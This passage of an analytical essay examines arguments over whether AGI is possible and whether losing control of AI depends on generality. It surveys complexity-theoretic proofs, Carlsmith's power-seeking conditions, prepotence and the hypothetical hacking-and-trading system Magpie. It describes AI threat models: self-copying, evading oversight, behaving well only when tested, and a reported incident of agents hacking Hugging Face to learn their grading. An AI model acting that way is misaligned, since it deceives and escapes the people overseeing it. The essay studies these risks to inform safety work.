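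He also doubts that everything running on a computer is simple in the relevant sense. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by a few fixed rules, yet one has to run the game to see what it will do. Neural networks change constantly during training, sometimes in ways that may be chaotic. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a program can produce output resembling that of a complex system without being one, and they regard ChatGPT's answers as an example. This may be a good answer on whether the brain is a computer, but it does not help with control, because a machine affects the world through its output, whatever kind of system produced it.

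### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a different argument. They accept that thinking is a form of computation and that a machine could in principle do it, but argue that building such a machine is infeasible in practice. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour and can use any machine-learning method, including ones not yet invented. They call her task the "AI-by-Learning" problem.

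Each item of data is a pair (*s*, *b*), where *s* is a situation and *b* is something a person might do in it. Ingenia can draw as many pairs as she likes from a distribution *D*, and her program must not exceed a given size. She has to find an algorithm *A* such that, for situations drawn at random,

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B<sub>s</sub>* is the set of human-like ones in situation *s*, so the fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and Ingenia's algorithm has to beat 1% by the margin ε(*n*), where *n* is the amount of information needed to describe a situation. The margin may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1/*n<sup>d</sup>* for some fixed *d*. Her method does not have to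 work every time, but its probability of success must meet the same kind of lower limit.

Van Rooij and her colleagues argue that even this easy-looking test is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>, and intractable if no method does. For *n* = 100, a method that needs *n*<sup>3</sup> steps takes a million, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. If a method needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps instead, the same computer takes about 40 trillion years. Small cases of an intractable problem may therefore be solvable, but larger ones soon need impossible amounts of time or data. Formally, the result is that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for a huge class of other problems. Computer scientists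 generally believe that these have none.

The proof relies on another problem, "Perfect-vs-Chance", which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable. The solver draws pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit, and must determine which of two cases holds, having been promised that one does. Either some efficient program below a given size always predicts *y* correctly from *x*, or no program below that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Telling the two cases apart is hard even though they are so different.

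Van Rooij and her colleagues then connect the two problems, a technique known as reduction:

1. Suppose that Ingenia has an efficient method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give her method the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, with *x* as the situation and *y* as the human behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh pairs. Do this many times and keep the program that scores best.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". If not, answer "chance".

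If a perfect predictor exists, Ingenia's method will find a better-than-chance program in at least one of the repeated runs. If none exists, a program can pass the test only by luck, which enough fresh pairs will expose. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, and since nothing can do that, her method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human in casual tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. Building the mind piece by piece would not help, because if engineers could efficiently model each ability and efficiently join the models, they would have an efficient method for building the whole. Van Rooij and colleagues direct this conclusion at companies that describe AGI as inevitable.

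### Guerzhoy's objection

The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, finds a gap in the proof at the step that applies Ingenia's method to the Perfect-vs-Chance pairs. That method only has to work on human behaviour, but the pairs can come from any distribution, so a method that learns human behaviour might well fail on them.

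Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players' moves follow the rules of chess, and the natural scenes that people respond to have regularities too. A learning method could exploit this structure and be useless on data without it, so it could fail on Perfect-vs-Chance and still succeed on human behaviour.

The proof works if AI-by-Learning requires a method that works for every distribution, and the paper's appendix does describe a method that learns "regardless of the distribution". But then it is a theorem about learning in general, showing that some functions cannot be learned efficiently from examples, which was already well known. It doesn't rule out a method that works for a particular distribution.

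Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that people have labelled according to what is in each picture. The mathematics stays the same if "AGI" is replaced by "image recognition in ImageNet" throughout. A neural network learned to classify the photographs in 2012, so this conclusion is false. The example is especially close because labelling a picture is itself human behaviour in response to a situation.

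A defender could reply that intractability is about what happens as *n* grows, and that ImageNet might just be a small case. This is a fair point about the mathematics, but it weakens the conclusion about AGI, because human situations are limited in size too and the theorem does not give a value of *n* at which learning becomes infeasible.

Another possible defence is that people with pen and paper can, in principle, carry out any computation, so human behaviour might include examples as hard as any in Perfect-vs-Chance. Guerzhoy doubts that people really carry out arbitrary algorithms, because they can hold so little in memory. If they write down the intermediate steps and these go into the data, learning may become easier. Some human behaviour is certainly unlearnable, such as the output of someone encrypting messages with a secret random key, but nobody would deny that a machine had general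 intelligence just because it couldn't predict that output.

A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive biases, the assumptions built into a learning method. No method is best for every problem, but one may suit a particular problem well, as convolutional neural networks suit images. To prove that achieving AGI by learning is infeasible, somebody would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that no method has the right biases for it. Guerzhoy's objection removes the theorem's support for the claim that AGI is infeasible, because the theorem concerns arbitrary data and people do not behave arbitrarily. He does not claim that a repaired proof is impossible, or that engineers will find the right biases.

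### Would people stay in control if AGI were impossible?

A proof that AGI is impossible would not change the probability of losing control of AI if AGI is never achieved. The last step in Landgrebe and Smith's argument, from "no AGI" to "without fear", therefore needs a further premise, that only a machine with human-level intelligence could escape human control.

The way they use words counts against the conclusion that there is nothing to control. They classify ChatGPT as narrow AI, however many subjects it covers, because they think it cannot respond to anything really new. They also accept that AlphaGo is better at Go than any human, though they would not call it intelligent. So a machine can outperform people without having intelligence in their sense. They set no limit on how many activities this could happen in, or on how important those activities could be. Rapaport notes that an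 AGI that failed to understand a pun "might still 'rule the world'".

The Ingenia theorem would leave a similar gap even if Guerzhoy were wrong, because it is about learning to behave like a human being, and a machine does not have to be human-like to be hard to control. AlphaZero beats human players, for example, even though it learned by playing against itself instead of imitating them.

Simon similarly argues that even if there are limits to how well any computer can cope with the world, some computers might still do better than people at "power-seeking tasks", as people do better than chimpanzees. Landgrebe and Smith reply that seeking power requires a will, which no computer can have. If by "will" they mean an inner state, their reply is like Searle's argument and doesn't limit what machines do. If they mean a tendency to choose whatever leads to a certain result, a chess program already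 has that tendency within its game. A machine can also do harm without wanting anything, as Wiener's bottle factory does when it bankrupts its owner.

Complexity could even make control harder. The reviewer for Astral Codex Ten suggests reading Landgrebe and Smith's book as an argument that AI *alignment*, rather than AI itself, is impossible. People often build things they don't understand, and if intelligent systems are complex, nobody will be able to formally guarantee that they are safe. Landgrebe and Smith would object that machines are logic systems and therefore predictable. But their own examples of logic systems include a nuclear reactor, which they say becomes a complex system when it gets out of control. And a trading program could be entirely predictable in testing, then trade in a market that, on their account, nobody can model.

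The same unpredictability would also limit the machine. If no computer can forecast markets, elections or wars very far ahead, then no computer can reliably carry out a long plan to take power from people who are resisting it. This is probably the most useful contribution of Landgrebe and Smith's argument to the debate about control. It makes it less likely that a machine could foresee and defeat every countermeasure, as Bostrom fears, but a machine could still do damage without foreseeing it.

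## The view that AGI is the wrong concept and control is an ordinary engineering task

Landgrebe and Smith treat AGI as a definite goal that nobody can reach. Other critics expect machines to become extremely capable but object to the goal itself, because they think "general intelligence" describes neither those machines nor people. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue this at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026).

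Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made people good at what kept their ancestors alive and poor at most other things. They think people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. People find walking across a cluttered room easier than playing chess, but for computers chess is easier. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest chess player of all time, is good only by human standards, which are low. It is now fairly easy to write a program that plays far better than he does.

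The paper sets three tests for a definition of AGI: it must describe something possible, be consistent, and give researchers a way to measure progress. Legg and Hutter's definition, about achieving goals in a wide range of environments, fails the first test because their range includes every computable environment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". That fails the second test because a system limited to human tasks isn't general. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That fails the third test because the list of tasks keeps growing, so nobody can assess whether a system meets the definition.

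The charge of inconsistency would disappear if everyone said "human-level AI" instead of "AGI". Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the term matters because it names the goal of a whole field, and researchers who think human intelligence is general may settle for imitating it. That may be a good reason to choose a different goal, but it has no bearing on whether anyone could control the resulting AI.

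In *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025), Mueller extends the complaint to governments, describing AGI in the subtitle as "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". A government that agreed would still have to keep control of existing AI systems.

### No free lunch

To show that a truly general system is infeasible, Goldfeder and colleagues cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns methods of searching. Imagine a finite number of places to look, each holding one of a finite set of values. A method looks in one place at a time, never in the same place twice, and may use what it has found so far to decide where to look next. Let *f* be one way of filling the places, and let *v* be the list of values that the method finds in its first *m* looks. For any two methods *a* and *b*,

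Σ<sub>*f*</sub> P(*v* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> P(*v* | *f*, *m*, *b*)

where the sum runs over every possible *f*. In other words, all methods do equally well on average if every conceivable problem counts the same.

An example with three boxes shows why. Each box either holds a coin or is empty, so there are eight ways to fill them. Someone who opens them from left to right until they find a coin will find it in the first box in four of the eight cases, in the second in two, and in the third in one. In the remaining case, all the boxes are empty. Opening them from right to left gives the same numbers, and so does any other rule, however clever.

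Now suppose the right-hand box always has a coin, which leaves only four of the eight cases. Starting from the right finds a coin in the first box every time, while starting from the left takes 1.75 boxes on average. The right-to-left method is faster because it suits the way the boxes are filled.

The theorem therefore rules out only a method that is best for every conceivable problem. A method could still be excellent at every problem anyone will actually face, because most conceivable problems are patternless, while the real world has patterns, like the boxes with a coin always on the right. Guerzhoy found the same gap in the Ingenia theorem. The theorem also can't rule out a machine with the range of a human being, since it applies to brains as much as to computers and brains already have that range.

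Goldfeder and colleagues make a separate argument about energy. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but learning arithmetic helps with both accountancy and physics. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, though it can hurt when they compete for the same capacity.

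Their best evidence is AlphaFold, which its developers designed solely to predict the shapes of proteins. They doubt that a system built both to do this and to fold laundry would match it, unless that system developed specialised parts inside. This exception matters for control because a system that passes each job to the right specialised part may not be "general" in their sense, but whoever has to stop it is still dealing with one system that can do many things.

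### General or universal?

Hassabis had already objected to LeCun's view in a December 2025 post on X, saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, which nobody claims people can do. Hassabis calls the brain general in the way that a Turing machine is, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. On this view, a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data.

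Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which they don't think is obvious, real brains have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A simple calculation supports this. A rule that takes thirty yes-or-no facts and returns a yes or a no can be written as a table with 2<sup>30</sup> entries, or about a billion. Nearly all such rules have no description much shorter than the table, so no person could learn them.

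But no person would want to, and a machine trying to avoid being switched off would have no use for such a rule either. The disagreement is about how many of all possible problems a mind can solve. Control depends on the small share that people care about, including those that involve banks, armies and off switches. A machine that could solve only those problems would be highly specialised by the paper's standards and could still be very hard to control.

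### The machine they want instead

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the concept of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI). An SAI could adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They leave open what counts as useful. They measure progress by how quickly the system learns something new, which they think is easier to test than an endless list of skills.

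An SAI is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine, except that it may have to learn an activity first. But it could learn to persuade people, break into computers and design better AI, so the new name doesn't make the control problem smaller. Goldfeder and colleagues do not discuss control.

A machine's need to learn might help with control, because operators could notice it practising a dangerous skill and stop it. However, the research programme aims to make learning faster, which would give operators less warning. Fast learning also makes tests before release less informative, because a system that picks up new skills in hours may soon be able to do much more than it could when tested. Wiener's checkers program was a very small-scale example of such a system.

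The paper's emphasis on specialists is more reassuring. A protein program that represents only molecules cannot plan to prevent people from switching it off, and engineers who combined several such programs could design the connections themselves. If developers built only specialists, much of the danger that worries Bostrom would go away. But the system that produced the specialists on demand would then be the concern, and the definition of SAI describes that system.

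### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, meaning a tool that people can keep control of without "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". They make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and later that year they explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

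Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent, because intelligence is not a single scale for ranking a mouse, a person and a machine. They prefer to talk about capability and power, with power meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today have almost the same biology as their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have given them vastly more power. AI is another such tool, so they think it should be compared with people who have AI to help them, and they see no useful sense in which AI would be the more intelligent of the two.

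They accept that AI will probably go on becoming more capable indefinitely. What they deny is that capable systems must become powerful. If only a system with a lot of power could cause a catastrophic loss of control, then

P(loss | capable) = P(powerful | capable) · P(loss | capable and powerful)

Bostrom and others who worry about superintelligence expect machines to have a lot of power, so they try to give machines goals that do not conflict with people's. Narayanan and Kapoor instead try to limit what machines can affect.

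Most of their methods come from existing branches of engineering, and Wiener's bottle factory shows how they would work. The principle of least privilege gives a system access only to what its task requires, so the factory's program could order glass but not borrow money. Monitoring would alert a manager when unsold bottles piled up. A circuit breaker would halt production when the pile passed a set limit, and a fail-safe would leave the machinery in a harmless state if the program crashed. Auditors would periodically check whether the factory was making a profit, which was the owner's purpose. None of this requires the program to understand or share that purpose.

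Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action. They think the person would end up approving actions without checking them, or that companies requiring approval would lose to less careful competitors. They also don't rely much on training models to refuse bad requests, because a model often lacks the context that would show what its work is for. The same persuasive email could be marketing or part of a fraud. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of supervising AI, and they expect companies to want this because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be commercially useful.

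Narayanan and Kapoor also answer the paperclip maximiser argument. They argue that a system would have to do well at less important decisions before anyone let it make important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it could take over the world's resources. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements settled the question. Critics reply that the risk from AI is more like that of nuclear war, because it depends on many choices that people have not made yet and that no measurement can reveal in advance.

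In 2026 they kept the framework but added conditions. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said that it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example because AI starts to improve itself. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't "particularly losing sleep over it". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation that will look for early signs of such a discontinuity. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They also write that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". This is compatible with the claim that control needs no drastic intervention, but it shows that calling AI "normal" doesn't mean little will have to change.

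### What slow adoption can show

Much of the 2025 essay is about how slowly new technology comes into use. Hospitals, courts and banks are slow to adopt it, partly because mistakes there can do serious harm, and self-driving cars needed more than two decades of gradual testing. Critics accept much of this but say it describes institutions, not the machines they adopt. A company might take thirty years to hand its decisions over to AI and still be unable to take them back.

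One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows the limits of caution. The company Epic made a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. The essay uses this to explain why careful institutions avoid complicated models. However, hospitals had already adopted the program when its fault came to light. They could at least stop using it, so ordinary accidents of this kind, however serious, don't settle the argument in the critics' favour.

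Giving AI systems gradually more important tasks is a good way to catch clumsy ones. A fault that shows up in one trial out of five has only about a 1% chance (0.8<sup>20</sup>) of going unnoticed through twenty trials. But a system that can tell when people are testing it, and behaves well only then, will pass nearly every time, however many trials they run. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", and point out that people can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. Their confidence about deception therefore depends on detection methods improving quickly enough. Slow adoption can give researchers more time to improve them, but it can't guarantee that they will succeed.

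Slow adoption also gives no protection against risks that arise before a system reaches any customer. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay claimed that risks come mainly from using AI, not from developing it. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, September 2026) describes an incident that counts against this claim. During an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. The agents were still being tested, so the caution of hospitals and banks was irrelevant. But the incident is a good argument for least privilege, one of the methods the essay recommends, because agents without internet access could not have carried out the hack.

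Those methods also work only if competing companies keep using them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that companies will always be tempted to let AI complete larger tasks without supervision, but they expect the resulting mistakes to discourage this. Critics answer that a company in a race may accept mistakes to move faster. The essay contains evidence for both sides. Waymo, the self-driving car company with the strongest reputation for safety, did best, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. In social media, where it is much harder to trace a harm to a product, neither the market nor regulators acted in time. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so it doesn't cover Wiener's war machine.

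### How superhuman would the machines be?

The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI can do everything people do, but better. That may be right about jobs, theahura's main subject. But on control, Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that capabilities will grow without limit and still disagree with Bostrom about how much power capable machines would acquire.

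However, they assume an easier control problem by predicting that AI will far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks. They say chess is an exception because it rewards speed. They think trained people are already near the limit of what is possible in forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. If this is true, they say, control is much more tractable.

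Critics point to protein folding, where AI's advantage doesn't come from speed. Human methods had stalled at about 40% accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that by 2026 language models forecast better than the median member of the public but were still roughly a year's progress behind the best human forecasters. The evidence on persuasion fits the prediction less well. In a 2025 controlled study, GPT-4 was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates when it had personal information about its opponents. However, people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the study doesn't test whether AI could persuade them to harm themselves or their employers.

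If AI did become far more capable than people, comparing it with people who have AI to help them would be less reassuring. In a chess team of a person and a program, the person can hardly do better than play the program's moves. The person has authority over the program but no way to judge its advice. People using one AI system to restrain another would be in the same position and need some reason to trust the system helping them.

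The two groups of critics who reject AGI as a goal or a milestone disagree with each other. Goldfeder and colleagues want machines that can learn to beat people at any task, while Narayanan and Kapoor find control tractable partly because they expect machines to far outperform people at only a few tasks. If Goldfeder and colleagues succeed, Narayanan and Kapoor would lose one of their main reasons for optimism and have to rely entirely on limiting what the machines can reach.

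Dropping the word "AGI" does fix one difficulty, because the equation for the probability of losing control can do without P(G):

P(loss) = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> P(*c*) · P(loss | *c*)

Here each *c* describes what the most capable systems of the period can do and what people let them do, and together the descriptions cover every possibility. None of them has to mention AGI, so showing that the idea of AGI is incoherent would not remove any term from the sum. Goldfeder and colleagues mention a test for machine intelligence proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which is to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. A system that could break into any computer network would add to the sum whether or not it could pass this test.

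## The view that control depends on particular powers, not on generality

To describe the control problem without the term "AGI", one has to specify which capabilities would make a system hard to control. Several researchers have tried to do this without requiring machines to match people at everything.

### Powers and effects

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives three conditions: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

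Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that "grant significant power in today's world". Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, hacking, persuasion and military strategy. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans to achieve an objective. AlphaGo does this, unlike a thermostat. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't doing it either, unless it writes the plan to bring something about. A system has strategic awareness if its plans draw on a model that can represent the effects of gaining or keeping power. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo lacks this awareness because its model covers only the Go board.

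The conditions are meant to pick out systems that might resist correction. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A machine that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people intervene. Carlsmith worries about a machine that has an objective people don't share, recognizes that power would help achieve it, and is capable enough in some area to gain that power.

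Carlsmith left AGI off the list partly because specialised systems could also be very dangerous. A program that was very good at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread widely. He deliberately set the threshold low. Some systems above it might threaten nobody, and he doubts that any threshold would pick out all the dangerous systems and no others. In 2021 he put the chance that systems meeting all three conditions would be feasible before 2070 at about 65%, and the chance that they would cause an existential catastrophe by then at about 5%. This implies about an 8% chance of catastrophe if they became feasible. (A year later he raised the 5% to more than 10%.) Once such systems are feasible, the risk depends on whether people build them, give them bad objectives and fail to correct them in time.

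Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define the danger by an AI system's effects. They call a system "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, including through farming and industry, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone alive agreed to try. People might still be able to influence the form of the change.

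This definition doesn't mention goals, plans or intelligence. Critch and Krueger avoid starting from superintelligence because Bostrom's arguments that it would be unstoppable seem to assume something like a rational agent. They describe several ways a system could become prepotent, including doing science and engineering better than all the world's experts combined, manipulating whole nations into giving up their resources, or copying itself and using up the Earth's resources too fast for anyone to intervene. They compare this last possibility to a virus, which can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than it and only has to get past its immune system.

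Critch and Krueger expect that a prepotent system built without great care would probably make the Earth unlivable for people, even if it weren't hostile. Their reason is that people can survive only in a narrow range of temperature, air and water conditions, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars.

A prepotent system is unstoppable by definition, so the difficult question is which systems would be prepotent. Critch and Krueger only sketch an answer. By contrast, engineers could in principle check for Carlsmith's three conditions before deployment, but a system that met all three might still be easy to stop.

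### Propensity and opportunity

A system with dangerous powers may lack the tendency or the opportunity to use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore describes three factors that would together allow loss of control: capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. The report's strict definition of loss of control includes cases where people could regain control only at extreme cost.

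The report lists relevant capabilities, including an AI system's ability to plan over the long term, deceive, persuade, evade oversight, predict what people believe and want, and copy itself. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough, and at what level. The report defines all these capabilities by what a system observably does, so it avoids Landgrebe and Smith's question of whether a machine could have a will.

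The list also includes situational awareness, which covers a system's ability to tell whether it is being tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) likewise counts situational awareness as a precondition, alongside conditions that resemble Carlsmith's. Recognising a test takes much less knowledge than strategic awareness does, since a system might spot a test from its wording without understanding anything about governments or markets.

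A harmful propensity can come from an instruction as well as from a fault in training. Someone might tell the system to undermine human control, so even a perfectly obedient one could do it. For the environment, the international report considers how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access and what it has permission to do. A system with access to cloud computing might rent computers to run copies of itself, which a customer service chatbot can't do.

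In September 2026 a United Nations panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, applied a similar scheme to the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control more broadly, as humans being unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system, even if only temporarily. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report and co-chairs the panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system.

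Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treats the hack mainly as a failure to align a model rather than a failure of corporate oversight. The panel accepts that the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity. If all three factors were necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented the hack, so the two sides disagree mostly about what to fix. The panel argues for working on the models as well because today's safeguards may stop working once agents can understand and plan around them.

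### Measuring generality separately

In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) think many discussions of intelligence mix up capability, generality and control. They show how to measure each in a toy world, where an agent on a grid has a fixed number of steps to reach a goal. Some squares are pits that trap any agent that enters.

The difficulty *h* of a layout is 1 minus the probability that an agent moving at random would reach the goal in time. Let *S*(*h*) be the success rate of the agent under test on layouts of difficulty *h*. Its capability is the area under this curve:

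capability = ∫ *S*(*h*) d*h*

An agent's generality is roughly how steeply its curve of success against difficulty falls. Suppose one agent solves every layout up to difficulty 0.5 and none beyond that. Another has learned to find goals only in the upper half of the grid, and solves half the layouts at every difficulty. Both have a capability of 0.5, but the first agent is more general because its curve drops sharply, while the specialist's is flat.

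"Control" here means the agent's own reliability, not people's control over it. Burden and Hernández-Orallo measure it as

control = average of (*H*<sub>max</sub> − *H*)

where *H* is the entropy of the squares the agent visits, a measure of how unpredictable its path is, and *H*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible entropy. The average covers only layouts where the agent is very likely to succeed.

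They claim that more control means less risk of falling into a pit, but their definition doesn't guarantee this. In a layout where the agent nearly always succeeds, it can rarely fall into a pit, because a fall would make success impossible. Most of the danger is in the layouts where it often fails, which the measure leaves out. They also point out that reliability makes an agent safer only if its goals are acceptable, and would make a burglar, for example, more harmful.

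They expect risk to rise with generality, because a broad system takes longer to test. But they also note that generality can make a system more predictable. If an assistant can do every easy task, its users won't be surprised by an easy task it fails. That predictability is a good reason not to treat generality itself as the hazard.

### A system that is good at only two things

Suppose a bank builds a system called Magpie. It can break into computers better than any team of human experts, and it can trade and move money better than any fund manager. It can't do anything else, such as hold a conversation, recognise a cat or plan a holiday, so nobody would call it AGI.

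Magpie meets Carlsmith's condition of advanced capability, since hacking is one of his examples. If it only lists security flaws for the bank's staff, it isn't an agentic planner, so suppose that it also plans and carries out its own operations. Strategic awareness is harder to judge. Magpie might be able to predict from its model of computer networks that a copy on another machine will keep running when the original stops, but it couldn't predict what a regulator or an army would do after a wave of thefts. Carlsmith says that strategic awareness comes in degrees, so it is unclear whether Magpie meets his conditions.

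Critch and Krueger would judge Magpie by its effects on the world, not by whether it plans or understands anything. If it copied itself onto most of the world's computers and emptied bank accounts, it could cause the worst financial crisis in history. But it would probably not be prepotent, because if everyone cooperated, people could disconnect the networks, cut off the electricity and go back to paper for a while.

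That shutdown would be extremely costly, though, so Magpie could meet the international report's standard for loss of control. The report excludes Magpie only because its definition is limited to general-purpose AI. This is a choice about scope, and the reasoning about capabilities, propensity and environment also applies to Magpie. Its propensity might come from a thief's instructions. The bank would provide a critical environment, and Magpie could gain further access by breaking into other systems. A good enough hacker can therefore change its own environment, which makes limits on access less dependable. Carlsmith makes the same point about people when he says that keeping a contractor out of the company bank account works only if the contractor isn't too good at hacking. Under the UN panel's definition, the bank would lose control as soon as it could not reliably stop Magpie, even if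 this lasted only an afternoon.

Scores on Burden and Hernández-Orallo's measures depend on which tasks the test includes. Suppose that computer security and finance make up 2% of the tasks at every level of difficulty, and that Magpie succeeds at all of those tasks and no others. Its curve is flat at 0.02, so it scores 0.02 out of 1 for capability and very low for generality. If the test covered only computer security, Magpie would score close to 1 for capability. An average over all tasks could therefore make a dangerous specialist look harmless, unless the testers gave extra weight to tasks that confer power. Carlsmith's first condition does this by including only such tasks.

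None of these accounts requires Magpie to recognise a cat, but they differ on whether it has to plan, how much it has to understand about people, and how bad the outcome has to be.

### Is this AGI under another description?

The Magpie example also shows why someone might think that generality matters after all. Magpie may be unbeatable inside a computer network, but its opponents can also act outside it. Engineers can cut cables, courts can cancel transactions and governments can issue new money. One successful countermeasure is enough to stop Magpie, so it has to survive all of them. To do that, it would need to understand engineering, law, politics and human behaviour, which is much of what an AGI would have to understand. This argument goes further than Müller and Cannon's point that a chess program can't leave the board by getting better at chess.

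The definitions partly support this objection. Carlsmith requires a strategically aware system's models to be "broad, informed, and sophisticated enough" to represent the effects of gaining power over people. One of Critch and Krueger's routes to prepotence is to outperform all the world's scientists and engineers, which is more than most definitions of AGI require. If these lists describe AGI without naming it, a proof that AGI is impossible would also rule out most of the danger they describe.

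Some experimental evidence also supports this view. The international report found that AI models could carry out some of the steps needed to copy themselves onto new computers, but could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computing. The report came out in February 2026 and compared models that were older still, so it is weak evidence of what the best systems can do now. But it illustrates how lacking one mundane skill can ruin a plan that also requires more impressive ones.

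A more practical version of the objection is that dangerous powers could exist without generality, but developers won't build them that way. Carlsmith gives two reasons to take this seriously. First, training a model on huge amounts of internet text makes it hard to keep the model ignorant of its strategic situation. Second, for tasks with little training data, such as running a company, it may be most efficient to train one broad system and then adapt it.

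The reply is that breadth comes in degrees, and a system may become dangerous before it has a person's breadth. It is much easier to know that an engineer can cut a cable than to repair one. A small increase in breadth could also make a big difference. If Magpie learned to write a simple job advertisement, it could use its money to hire somebody to pass an identity check for it.

Carlsmith also warns against assuming that a machine needs the abilities a person would use for the same task. He observed in 2021 that self-driving cars had little general understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected driving to require it. Critch and Krueger's virus is an even simpler case, because it doesn't understand its host at all. However, the virus faces an immune system, which has far fewer ways to respond than humanity does.

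The reply refutes the claim that a system must be a complete AGI before people can lose control of it, but it doesn't show how much less than AGI would be enough. Something like Magpie might be enough to cause a damaging loss of control that people eventually reverse. The objection is much stronger for permanent control over people who are fighting back, which could require abilities nearly as broad as an AGI's.

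### What evidence would separate the two views

If the objection is right, systems should remain easy to stop until their abilities are nearly as broad as people's. If the reply is right, some systems with large gaps in their abilities should already be able to evade monitoring, acquire resources and survive attempts to shut them down.

Comparing the scores of existing models wouldn't settle this, because developers train the same models to do many things at once, so hacking and general knowledge might improve together even if neither depended on the other. A better experiment would train specialists like Magpie in a sealed simulation and have human defenders try to stop them. The defenders could use only technical measures at first, but later they could also cut the power, freeze accounts or change the law. If the specialists did well at first but always lost once the defenders had these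 extra options, that would support the objection. If a little extra knowledge of people then let the specialists start winning, that would support the reply.

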